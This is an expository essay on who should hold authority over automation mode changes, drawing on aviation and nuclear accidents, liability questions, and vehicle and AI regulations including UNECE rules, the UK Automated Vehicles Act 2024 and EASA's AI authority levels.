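Mode error, or mode confusion, occurs when an operator acts as if the system were in one mode when it is in another. It is one cause of automation surprise, a broader term for cases in which operators fail to follow or anticipate what the automation does. Other causes are a wrong entry that takes effect hours later and a mode change that the software makes by itself. Inagaki, whose take-off model allows for system authority, names such surprises as a drawback of automation at level 7 or above, but the Strasbourg crew had one at a level where the pilots made the decision.

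People are poor at noticing mode changes partly because of how they monitor a system that usually works. Olson reports that pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check particular displays to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect, rather than scanning all the instruments in turn as they used to. This is efficient, but it works badly for unexpected changes. In some aircraft, for example, entering a different landing runway makes the flight management computer delete all the height restrictions on the approach. Pilots often miss the deletion because they have no reason to look for it.

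Pilots may also miss an error when they look in the right place. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page they needed still failed to detect the error. The page was crowded with numbers that looked alike. The computer also holds far more information than it can display at once, so pilots have to suspect a problem and remember which page would show it.

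Complicated mode logic makes this harder. Gawron describes work by Vakil and Hansman, who counted the independent paths through the automation of four Boeing airliners. By this measure, the logic for changing modes was extremely complex. The mode changes with the most paths were also the ones that 93 surveyed pilots found troublesome. This makes it less likely that the accidents came only from careless crews, since many ordinary pilots struggled with the same parts of the system. But pilots who answer a survey about complexity may be the ones most bothered by it.

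This research weakens one of the arguments for leaving mode changes to the operator. Pilots may not know about a change they did not ask for, as Billings and Woods objected, but pilots who did ask for one may be less likely to check it, because they already believe they know the result. A system that repeated the selected mode back in words, such as "descending at 3,300 feet a minute", might have helped the Strasbourg crew more than any change in who had authority.

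### Operators who stopped the cooling

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the system made the right change and the operators reversed it. On 28 March 1979, one of the plant's two reactors shut down after a fault in its water supply. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. About two minutes later, emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the reactor. The operators soon turned one pump off and cut the flow from the other to a small fraction of its capacity.

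The operators had reasons for doing so. A light on the control panel had gone out, which they took to mean that the relief valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. No gauge directly measured how much water covered the fuel, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser, which was rising because steam elsewhere in the system was pushing water into it. They had learned in training not to let the pressuriser fill completely, since the plant would then lose its means of controlling the pressure. More than 100 alarms were sounding as they tried to make sense of this.

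The operators had much more time than any of the pilots. The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes before someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. By then the fuel had begun to overheat, and about half of it eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling running.

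The system started the pumps automatically, but the operators could override it. A system they could not override would arguably have saved the reactor, because the pumps responded to low pressure, which was a better sign of lost water than the level the operators were watching. On the Lion Air flight, the system had a false reading, while the captain could see that the nose was falling. A rule that the system should prevail would therefore have had opposite results in the two cases.

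Making it harder for the operators to stop the emergency pumps could have created a different danger, because operators do sometimes need to stop them. It would have been safer to show them the valve's true position, which would have given them a reason to leave the cooling on.

### An aircraft that nobody was flying

Helios Airways flight 522 left Larnaca in Cyprus for Athens on 14 August 2005. The switch that controls cabin pressure had been left in manual mode instead of automatic after a maintenance check. The crew missed it during their own checks, so the Boeing 737 climbed without pressurising the cabin. At about 12,000 feet, a horn warned of the low pressure. On the ground, the same horn means the aircraft is not correctly set up for take-off, and the crew apparently mistook it for a false take-off warning.

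The pilots kept climbing while the captain discussed a supposed cooling fault with an engineer by radio. They made their last radio call about eight minutes after the horn began, then both lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The autopilot followed the route they had programmed, levelled off at 34,000 feet and circled near Athens until the fuel ran out. Fighter pilots who intercepted the aircraft saw the first officer slumped over and the captain's seat empty. A flight attendant with an oxygen supply reached the controls, but too late to save the aircraft. All 121 people on board died.

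The pilots had full authority for those first eight minutes but misunderstood the warning. For more than two and a half hours afterwards, nobody with the skill to fly the aircraft could use that authority, and the automation had no authority to descend on its own. The accident is a clear case for system authority, because an automatic descent like the one on the Colorado King Air could have started while the passengers and crew could still recover.

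It is less clear what would have happened if the system had started a descent at the first horn, because the pilots, who were conscious and believed they had a different problem, might have cancelled it. A system that could restart the descent after they stopped responding would still have had a good chance of saving them. Repeated activation made MCAS so dangerous, but it would have helped here because the reading was correct and the crew could no longer act.

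### Misleading information, and who had time to correct it

Each accident involved information that misled one of the parties, though not always through a faulty sensor. The times in the table are approximate.

| Accident | What was misleading | Who was misled | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | An angle-of-attack sensor | The system | 9 minutes |
| Qantas 72 | False spikes from one of three data units | The system | Less than 2 seconds |
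| Nagoya | A go-around mode the crew thought they had cancelled | The crew | 1½ minutes |
| Strasbourg | A descent figure that meant something else in the active mode | The crew | 1 minute |
| Three Mile Island | A valve light and the pressuriser level | The operators | More than 2 hours |
| Helios 522 | A horn with two meanings | The crew | 8 minutes before the last radio call |

The Qantas flight was the only case in which the crew had too little time to respond even if they had understood the problem. Slow human reactions therefore explain fewer of these cases than they seem to. Most of the crews lacked a clear indication of what the system was doing or which reading was wrong, and more authority would have helped them little without it.

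Dependence on a single source of information recurs in these cases. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the operators at Three Mile Island relied on one light for the position of the valve. Qantas 72 had three sources, but the software still accepted a false value. Additional sources help only if the system or the operator handles disagreement between them sensibly.

A clear announcement was more consistently missing. The Lion Air crew had no indication that MCAS had acted. The Nagoya and Strasbourg cockpits displayed the active mode, but not in a way that made the crews understand it. The Helios horn was impossible to miss but misleading. An announcement has to identify what has changed, because an operator who knows only that something is wrong may correct the wrong thing.

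Two of the crashes were much harder to prevent because the automation kept acting against the pilots' corrections. MCAS started again after each correction, and at Nagoya the autopilot kept moving the stabiliser as the crew pushed against it. In both cases the pilots could override the system, but to do so they had to stop fighting the aircraft, identify the system responsible and turn it off with a separate control. An override that responds to the pilot's first instinctive movement would require much less diagnosis, though it might cancel a correct intervention by the system when a frightened pilot pulls the wrong way.

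### Why accidents can't show which party errs more often

These cases were chosen because they ended badly, so they can't show how often systems or operators are right. Suppose a system takes over 1,000 times and is wrong in ten of them, and five of those mistakes cause accidents. Investigators would write five reports blaming the system. The 990 correct takeovers might leave no public record unless someone counts them, as the US Air Force does with Auto GCAS. Operators' correct decisions may also go unrecorded, because pilots who notice a wrong mode and change it usually just continue the flight.

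Accident rates per hour flown are poor estimates when there are so few accidents. The MAX fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash. One such event in that time gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of one in 20 million hours to one in 90,000. Boeing had counted 25 stall warnings, mostly from failed angle-of-attack sensors, in about 240 million hours on its 737s, or about one in ten million. That rate is within the interval, so the crash alone does not show that sensors failed more often on the MAX. On the earlier aircraft, the same failure would have given the pilots a false warning but could not have triggered MCAS.

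Successful interventions can also hide a danger from the people who most need to know about it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor of the same design as Three Mile Island. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as those at Three Mile Island later did, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer urged the company to send clearer instructions to other plants, but it had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened 18 months later.

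The Lion Air crew had an even closer warning. The pilots who flew the aircraft to Jakarta the night before reported some of the faults after landing, but did not mention that the stall warning had stayed on or that they had switched off the electric trim, which had kept them safe.

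## Who is responsible for a change the operator did not make

The captain of Lion Air flight 610 would be hard to blame for MCAS's nose-down commands, because he did not ask for them and did not know the system existed. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Yet aviation rules make the pilot in command responsible for the flight, and Billings argued that pilots should have authority because they have this responsibility. His argument assumes we know who is responsible, but that is much less clear when the system has made the change.

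### Blame, payment and what people could have prevented

"Responsible" can mean that someone deserves blame, or only that someone has to pay for the damage. People are responsible in one sense but not the other often enough that the premise linking authority to responsibility has to be examined separately for each.

People can't fairly be blamed for what they could not have prevented. To prevent a mode change, an operator has to know about it and have both a way to stop it and the time to do so. The crew of Qantas flight 72 lacked the time, and the Lion Air captain had switches that could stop the change but didn't know about the change. So an operator isn't to blame for a mode change just because the cockpit has an override.

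The duty to pay for harm, by contrast, does not always depend on fault or control. Employers commonly pay for damage their staff do at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, and in many countries manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if no one proves negligence. An airline can owe compensation for a crash even if it had no power to intervene in the cockpit. So having to pay for a system's mistakes is a poor reason to give someone authority over its modes.

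An operator may be to blame for a choice made before the accident. We blame drivers who fall asleep at the wheel if they set off knowing they were exhausted, even though they couldn't steer while asleep. The same reasoning applies to operators who consent to a change in advance. An Aegis commander who writes a careless firing rule is still to blame when the system fires under that rule, but it would be unfair to blame the commander for an interaction between rules that nobody could have foreseen.

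### The nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents, including Three Mile Island, and their press coverage. Elish argues that people tend to assign responsibility to a human who had only limited control over an automated system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) applies the idea to airliners, which software controls for most of a flight while US regulations and courts hold the pilots legally responsible.

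In March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but didn't predict that she would cross the car's path, and Uber kept the car's original emergency brake switched off while its own system drove. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

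But the safety driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone when her job was to watch the road. A person can be in a moral crumple zone and also be at fault. Her share of the blame was unfair because the company had given one person a task that people do badly, watching a system that usually works, and relied on her as its main protection against the software's mistakes.

Defenders of the usual practice can say that operators will pay more attention if they know they will be held responsible for the result. This is probably true where attention would help. But the threat of blame would not have helped the Lion Air crew, who were already paying attention. It may also do harm if it leads operators to hide their mistakes, as pilots already hide mental health problems.

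### Letting the maker or the company answer

If the operator should not answer for a system's decision, the manufacturer could. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability whenever its cars drove themselves. In some ways it makes more sense to hold the manufacturer responsible than the driver, because the manufacturer chose the sensors and thresholds and can correct every car it has sold.

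Courts can also hold people in the organisation responsible, not just the operator. Inagaki mentions the collision of two aircraft over southern Germany in July 2002. TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but both descended because a controller had told the first crew to descend. The controller was working alone that night, with some of his equipment out of service for maintenance. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide.

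The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a difficulty for this approach in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). If a machine learns from experience, its maker may be no more able than its operator to predict a particular action, and then neither has the control that blame requires. This is a problem for assigning blame but less of one for deciding who pays compensation, and a maker can still deserve blame for selling a system it had not tested well enough. The systems in the accidents described so far surprised their operators without learning from experience.

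Shifting responsibility to the manufacturer also changes its incentives. A manufacturer that is responsible only while its system is in control has a reason to hand the car back just before a crash, while one that is responsible for the whole journey has a reason to lock the driver out. A law that transfers responsibility therefore has to specify exactly when the transfer happens and who is responsible for a problem that begins before it and ends after it.

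### The pilot in command

Aviation law leaves almost all responsibility with the pilot. The US rule, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The International Civil Aviation Organization's rules of the air also give the pilot in command final authority, and they add that the pilot is responsible whether or not he or she is handling the controls, so switching on an autopilot does not change who is responsible.

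These rules determine which person is in charge, but they don't forbid the aircraft to start a mode change. The FAA certified Garmin's Autoland, and when it engaged automatically in Colorado, the two conscious pilots were still responsible for the flight. If both had been unconscious, one would still have been pilot in command under the rule, though unable to exercise that authority. The rule has no provision for transferring the pilot's authority to the aircraft.

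Giving pilots final authority in the cockpit does not prevent others from being held responsible too. Boeing's settlement, for example, did not depend on whether the pilots had been in command. Final authority establishes who must decide, but it is a poor guide to who was at fault when the cockpit misled the pilots.

### When a car must have a driver

Road law started from a similar position and has moved much further from it. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. On a strict reading, this hardly allows a car to act against its driver.

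Under an amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic that took effect in March 2016, systems that influence the driving are allowed if they meet the UN's technical rules for vehicles, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. A system that meets the UN rules can therefore satisfy the treaty even if the driver can't override it. Under a second amendment, Article 34 bis, which has applied since July 2022, the requirement for a driver counts as met while an automated driving system is in use, provided the system complies with the technical rules and with the law of the country where it operates.

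The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets the technical rules, which differ sharply on responsibility depending on whether the system assists or replaces the driver. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assistance systems that steer and control the speed while the driver supervises. Some can start a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, without the driver's request, but the driver is responsible whether or not they requested the manoeuvre.

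UNECE accepts that a system may not always follow the traffic rules when it starts a manoeuvre, because the rules vary so much between countries. The driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". But in the same introduction, UNECE warns that the better a system is, the less closely drivers are likely to supervise it. It adds that driver monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but can't directly detect mental disengagement.

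This comes close to writing a moral crumple zone into the rules. The driver is held responsible for a change the system started, on the assumption that the driver stays vigilant, even though the regulators themselves expect that vigilance to fade. The regulation does require that the driver be able to intervene at any time and that the system warn a driver who stops supervising. Whether these requirements make the driver's responsibility fair depends on how much time the driver has to stop a manoeuvre after seeing that it is wrong.

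### When the car may refuse to give control back

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) puts the system in "primary control" of cars that drive themselves on motorways. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, originally for speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, and an amendment in January 2023 raised the limit to 130. The driver has to switch the system on, so this first mode change follows the user-in-charge principle.

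In the introduction, UNECE says the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed UN rules allow exceptions. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the danger of a collision has passed. It may also weaken or ignore the driver's steering, braking or acceleration if it detects that this input is about to cause a collision. Inagaki and Sheridan called this kind of intervention hard protection.

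SAE J3016, an engineering standard that most of the car industry uses to classify automation, differs from Regulation 157 on when a system may delay handing over control. At level 3, the system drives but the user must be ready to take over, and the 2021 edition describes a system that disengages immediately when the user asks. At levels 4 and 5, the system can reach a safe stop without help, and it may delay disengaging. The reason seems to be that a level 3 system depends on the user, so it should not refuse the user's request. Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems but allows a delay in an emergency. J3016 only defines terms, so a car that meets the regulation can depart from J3016 without breaking the law.

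UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. One is UN Regulation No. 185, which is binding on countries that apply it, and the other is a template that countries such as the United States and China may choose to adopt. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, lists disabling the manual controls while the system drives as one possible safeguard against misuse, which means the regulators treat the operator's power to intervene as a hazard.

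Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reports that the forum also amended about ninety older regulations, partly to allow for cars without traditional driver controls. Changes to Regulations 157 and 171 were on the agenda of the same session. The people in a car without a steering wheel or pedals can't drive it carelessly, so the law has to hold someone outside the car responsible for the driving.

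### Britain's "user-in-charge"

In the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, "user-in-charge" means almost the reverse of the principle discussed so far. It refers to a person who is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The role is a legal one and gives the person no special say over mode changes.

While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge has an immunity and commits no offence through the way it drives, including its use of signals and lights. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or offences that depend on the person's own condition or qualifications, such as being drunk or unlicensed. It also doesn't cover people who tamper with the car so that the self-driving feature works where it shouldn't.

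An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for the system. This company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Cars that travel with no user-in-charge will instead have a licensed operator, responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the journey.

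The Act also protects drivers if a maker's system hands back control at a bad moment. A driver who has just taken over is not guilty of an offence that results from what the car did before, unless their driving afterwards fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. For example, if the car drifts too close to a lorry and returns control a second before they touch, the driver is not to blame for what the car did.

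None of this protects anyone yet, because nobody can be a user-in-charge without an authorised car. According to a copy of the Act current to June 2026, the UK Parliament had not brought the authorisation scheme into force. In September 2026, Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act* still described full implementation as in the future.

Under an older British law, from 2018, people injured in accidents involving automated vehicles don't have to work out whether the driver or the software made the mistake before they are compensated. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*, a law firm's guide, explains that the 2018 law confirmed insurers' role in compensating these victims. The insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

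### The power to stop under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act supports operator control of "high-risk" AI systems, but only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output, and can bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

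The Act leaves cars and civil aircraft mainly to their own safety laws, so Article 14 does not directly give a driver or a pilot an override. It may matter more for medical devices, but even there the power to stop a system does not include the power to approve each change before it happens, and a sleeping pump wearer can use neither. Stopping a system also depends on there being a "safe state" to stop in. A car can halt at the roadside, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent.

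Operators can't rely on the article yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that the EU has postponed the duties until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

### A driver faints on the motorway

Suppose a car that meets Regulation 157 is driving itself at 130 kilometres an hour on a British motorway, and the 2024 Act is fully in force. The driver faints. The system must have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it warns the driver, and within 15 seconds of starting the warning it demands that the driver take over. If the driver does not respond, it may begin to stop the car, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand.

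The table uses the longest times the regulation allows for detection and warning, and the shortest for the demand. It assumes that the British transition period, the time the driver has to take over, is the same ten seconds.

| Time since the driver fainted | What the car is doing | Driver's immunity for how it drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 seconds | Driving normally | Yes |
| 30 to 45 seconds | Driving and warning the driver | Yes |
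| 45 to 55 seconds | Driving and demanding a takeover | Yes |
| From 55 seconds | Slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on | No, unless the car fails to deal safely with the lack of response |

The car could travel nearly two kilometres before it begins to stop. Throughout that distance, the self-driving entity is accountable to the government for how the car behaves, and the driver is not responsible for anything it does.

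The last row looks harsh because the immunity ends while the driver is unconscious, but the Act softens this in two ways. The immunity survives if the car breaks the requirement to deal safely with an unanswered demand, for example by stopping in a fast lane when it could have reached the hard shoulder. Under the Act, the law must also not treat the car's behaviour as the user's doing when it wasn't. A driver without the immunity is in the position of one who did nothing, and English courts don't normally convict people for driving badly while unconscious.

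A driver who has an attack at the wheel may be held responsible if they had good reason to expect it, for example if they had already blacked out twice that month and ignored a doctor's advice. The immunity wouldn't protect them from a charge of driving while medically unfit, since it doesn't cover the driver's condition. This seems right, because the important choice was whether to get into the car, and the driver had the authority to make it.

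Drivers could find the immunity hard to prove. Those who claim it have to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not run out. If they say the car stopped unsafely, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the question, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, much depends on the car's records. Regulation 157 requires a data recorder that shows how the system and the driver interacted, but the maker understands those records far better than the driver does.

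If the same driver fainted in a car with only an assistance system under Regulation 171, the car would also warn and then stop, but the driver would have remained legally responsible throughout. This legal difference has little effect on blame if the driver is unconscious, but a much larger effect if the driver is awake.

### If the driver was awake and disagreed

Suppose instead that the driver is awake and hears the demand, but ignores it because the road looks clear and they want to finish a film. The car stops, and another vehicle hits it. The driver's immunity ended at the deadline, and they have no excuse such as having fainted. The Act requires the car to allow enough time to prepare and take over, so the driver could have prevented the stop and chose not to. Although the system started the change, it is fair to hold the driver responsible for the consequences of ignoring the demand.

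A driver might also object to the stop, perhaps because it is on a narrow bridge. Regulation 157 lets the driver take control during the manoeuvre by steering, or by taking hold of the wheel while attentive. The driver starts this change and takes on responsibility for the driving along with control, but not for the position the car had already put them in.

The hardest case is an emergency manoeuvre. The car brakes for something it has detected, but the driver sees an empty road and tries to override the braking by pressing the accelerator. If the system suppresses that input and the car behind runs into them, the British immunity still applies, because the self-driving feature was engaged and no takeover demand had expired. The driver, who had no authority over the braking, carries no blame, and the self-driving entity has to explain why the car braked.

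Responsibility is less neatly divided in ordinary cars with emergency brakes. Inagaki imagines a driver on a dark night whose car warns of an obstacle he can't see. While he wonders whether it is a false alarm, the car brakes. He is still legally the driver, but a court would probably not call him careless for braking he did not do. A driver whose assistance system starts a bad lane change is worse off. Under Regulation 171, that driver was supposed to be supervising and could intervene, so anyone looking for someone to blame will ask why the driver didn't steer back in the second or two available.

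## How designers and regulators combine the two principles

When a driver has only a second or two to stop a bad lane change, that is the result of a design decision. The designer could have made the car ask first, given the driver longer to object, or left lane changes to the driver. Few systems follow just one of the two principles for every mode change. Most combine them in one of five ways, and many use different ways for different changes.

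| Compromise | If the operator does nothing | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for consent | Nothing changes | Waiting for an answer is safe |
| Announce the change and allow a veto | The change goes ahead | The operator has time to object, and a wrong change does little harm |
| Warn, then act at the last safe moment | The system acts when time runs out | The system can calculate that moment, and few alarms are still false by then |
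| Act at once and allow an override | The action continues | Delay is costly, and the operator can undo a mistake |
| Act and lock the operator out for a time | The action continues | Stopping halfway would be worse than acting wrongly, and the system is very reliable |

### Choosing between them

Requiring the operator's consent suits work that can wait. O'Hara and Higgins visited the reactor designer NuScale in 2016, when its engineers planned to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room with as few as six operators. Automation had to handle most tasks, but the engineers kept the operators involved by dividing each start-up into automatic sequences. Operators check the result of each sequence before starting the next, and the start-up can safely pause while they decide. If the automation detects that the coolant needs more or less boron, which absorbs neutrons, it recommends a change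 that the operators can accept, modify or reject.

After an unexpected shutdown, the same design would silence that reactor's alarms and rearrange the main display without asking for consent. General Electric divided authority differently in its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, where the automation can't change a safety-related system and has to prompt the operators to do so. Both companies based the division on what a change affects, rather than on how busy the operators are.

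A veto needs more planning, because the operator must have time to notice the announcement, understand it and object. The system can wait no longer than the time until the hazard arrives minus the time the system needs to deal with it. If the hazard is 20 seconds away and the system needs 5 seconds, it can wait 15 seconds, which is enough if nearly all operators can object within 10. If the hazard is 8 seconds away, the system can wait only 3 seconds, and few operators could object in time.

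Auto GCAS waits as long as it can before acting, which is possible because the ground sets a definite limit. A threshold-suspend pump doesn't wait, because the wearer can easily undo an unnecessary stop. Locking the operator out is the most controversial compromise, and the best-known examples are in airliners and reactors.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether pilots should be able to exceed envelope protection limits. In normal operation, an Airbus A320 will not bank beyond about 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. It also will not exceed 2.5 g with the flaps up. The two limits are related because a level turn at 67 degrees of bank produces a load of about 2.5 g.

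On a Boeing 777, the control wheel begins to push back at a bank of about 35 degrees. A pilot can override this force by pushing harder, and turning the wheel all the way always gives full control. Inagaki and Sheridan would call the Airbus design hard protection and the Boeing design soft protection.

Hard limits help a pilot who needs the aircraft's maximum performance. After a ground proximity warning, an Airbus pilot can immediately pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will keep the aircraft just short of a stall. A pilot without this protection has to find that point by feel.

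The case for soft limits is that the aircraft's structure is stronger than the limit. Certification rules require an airliner to withstand its limit load without permanent damage and one and a half times that load without breaking. If the limit is 2.5 g, the structure must withstand 3.75 g without breaking. A hard limit keeps the pilot from using that margin, even to avoid hitting a mountain.

In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and the crew pulled roughly five g while recovering. The recovery bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail, but everyone survived. An aircraft with a hard limit of 2.5 g might not have recovered in time. But the 747 had rolled over because the crew mishandled the loss of power in one engine, and a hard limit on bank might have prevented the dive. The accident supports soft limits only for an aircraft already out of control.

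Hard limits also depend on good data. On Qantas flight 72, one such protection helped push the nose down in response to a false reading. Airbus reduces this danger by having the computers drop many of the limits when they detect unreliable data. This gives the pilot more authority, but at a difficult moment.

In June 2009, the automation on Air France flight 447 handed control back to the pilots after ice blocked the Airbus A330's speed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its protection against stalling. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Giving authority back to people when the system's information fails is sensible in principle, but the crew had to start flying by hand at night with unreliable speed readings and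 without a protection they normally had.

Accident rates can't show which company is right, because their aircraft also differ in displays, controls and training. The choice depends on whether pilots more often need to exceed a limit or exceed one by mistake. Mistakes are probably much more common, but a hard limit does the most harm in the rare cases its designer did not foresee.

### Reactors that shut themselves down

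A reactor's protection system compares measurements such as pressure, coolant flow and neutron levels with set limits. If a measurement crosses its limit, the system, without waiting for the operators' approval, inserts the control rods and stops the chain reaction within seconds.

Designers can allow this partly because the system doesn't rely on one sensor. Many reactors have four separate channels for each important measurement and shut down when any two detect a danger. Suppose each channel is wrong one time in 100, whether by reporting a danger that isn't there or by missing a real one. A false shutdown requires two wrong channels, which happens about one time in 1,700. Missing a real danger requires three, which happens about one time in 250,000. Both kinds of error are therefore rarer than with a single channel, provided the channels fail independently, which they would not do if all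 four shared a design fault.

A reactor also has a fairly safe state to go to. A needless shutdown costs money and puts some strain on the equipment, but it seldom endangers anyone. So designers let both the system and the operators start a shutdown, and they give the operators their own switches. They make a shutdown harder to stop than to start. Under IEEE 603, an engineering standard that US regulations incorporate, a protective action must run to completion once it has started, and returning to normal takes a deliberate act by the operators.

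This asymmetry is an attractive compromise because it lets whoever notices the danger first act on it. But it works only where everyone knows in advance which change is safe. Shutting down a reactor is usually safe, whereas neither climbing nor descending is always safe for an aircraft.

The fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, so something has to keep cooling it. Designers therefore plan for a period in which automatic or passive systems can do this without help from the operators. A common figure, used in Germany and Britain among other countries, is 30 minutes. Newer designs allow much longer. According to O'Hara and Higgins, NuScale's reactor pool could provide more than 30 days of passive cooling after a loss of power. The operators can use this time to find out what has happened instead of acting on their first guess.

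However, operators can still interfere during a period in which they don't need to act. At Three Mile Island, the operators had no need to touch the emergency cooling, but they cut it back within minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements for nuclear power plants state that protection systems must work without operator action for a justified period. The systems must also prevent operator actions that would undermine them, without counteracting correct actions.

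The last requirement is hard to meet fully because the system would have to identify which actions are correct. Designers can approximate it by blocking an action only while a clear condition holds, such as low pressure in the reactor. This block would have kept the pumps running at Three Mile Island, but it could also stop a correct action if pressure were low for some other reason.

### What regulators require of a mode change

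Reactor shutdown is an old and well-understood case. For automation that changes its role during normal work, regulators have written much less. The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, which the agency's staff use to assess control rooms, contain five rules on adaptive automation. O'Hara and Higgins reproduce them, and in substance they are:

1. Designers should define in advance what people and automation do in each mode.
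2. Operators should have controls for changing the automation.
3. If the automation can change without a request, operators should get notice and enough time to override the change if necessary.
4. In the same case, the interface should identify what triggered the change and how the automation has changed.
5. The interface should confirm that a change has taken place.

These rules allow the system to start a change, but the third normally requires a veto window. MCAS, as Boeing first designed it, would have failed the last three, because it gave the pilots no notice, no reason and no confirmation. The rules would have helped the crew at Strasbourg less, since they had chosen the mode themselves and it was displayed. Operators can still be mistaken about the mode when an interface satisfies the fifth rule.

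The first rule also has a drawback. Although it limits the number of modes operators have to remember and lets them train for each one, it leaves less room for the flexible delegation that Miller proposes. O'Hara and Higgins acknowledge that operators who can define a new division of work on the spot can fit it to the situation, but that doing so may take a lot of effort and nobody can train them for every division they might invent.

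The FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2003) takes a firmer position, though it applies to equipment the agency buys, such as air traffic control systems, and not to airliners. It requires ("shall") automated systems to keep the user in command, a rule the FAA bases on Billings. It also recommends ("should") that automation not veto the user's actions without a means of override, unless the user has too little time to decide. The FAA cites Inagaki's work on take-offs for this exception.

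The FAA also recommends letting users start an automated aid even if the system normally starts it. If users might need to exceed normal limits, the FAA recommends allowing a deliberate override, which is closer to Boeing's approach than to Airbus's.

The FAA recommends that adaptive automation should not start unexpectedly or when the user may not want it, but that it should start when the user is ignoring a critical amount of information. These recommendations are hard to reconcile. The FAA accepts that the system may have to start a change when workload rises quickly, but it gives designers no way to tell an overloaded controller from one who has sensibly chosen to ignore the information.

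NASA's standard for spacecraft, NASA-STD-3001, has only one relevant requirement in the edition that O'Hara and Higgins quote. Operators must have information on the status of the automation, including when it changes from one level to another. O'Hara and Higgins consider this essentially the same as the NRC's rule on advance notice. NASA's requirement seems closer to the rule on confirmation, because a spacecraft could meet it by informing the crew at the moment of the change, too late for a veto. Under NASA's standard, analysis determines when an alert is necessary.

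### Classes of authority for aviation AI

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how much authority they have. In its concept paper of March 2024, the agency divides the third level in two and explains what authority people keep.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | All decisions |
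| 1 | Helps with information and decisions | All decisions and actions |
| 2 | Can decide and act under human oversight | The power to override at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Remote monitoring |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | No part in the operation |

Inagaki's line between levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan's scale separates a system that asks for approval from one that acts unless someone objects. Both could belong to EASA's level 2, because the user can override either. EASA draws its main line at a higher level of automation, where the user loses the ability to override the system at any time. Under EASA's scheme, the user of a level 2 system remains accountable for the operation.

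The weakness of this classification is that an override may exist without being usable. MCAS was not an AI system, but the pilots could have switched it off at any point in the flight if they had known how. EASA seems aware of the problem. In its 2026 paper, it suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations, and it warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Both points are sound, but neither changes a system's level.

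Authority is also separate from how much harm a failure could do. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would at first accept machine learning trained on labelled examples only outside the two most critical classes of aviation software. A system in those classes would not be approved just because the operator could override it. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that its proposed rules would likewise classify systems by authority, with their effect on safety as an additional criterion.

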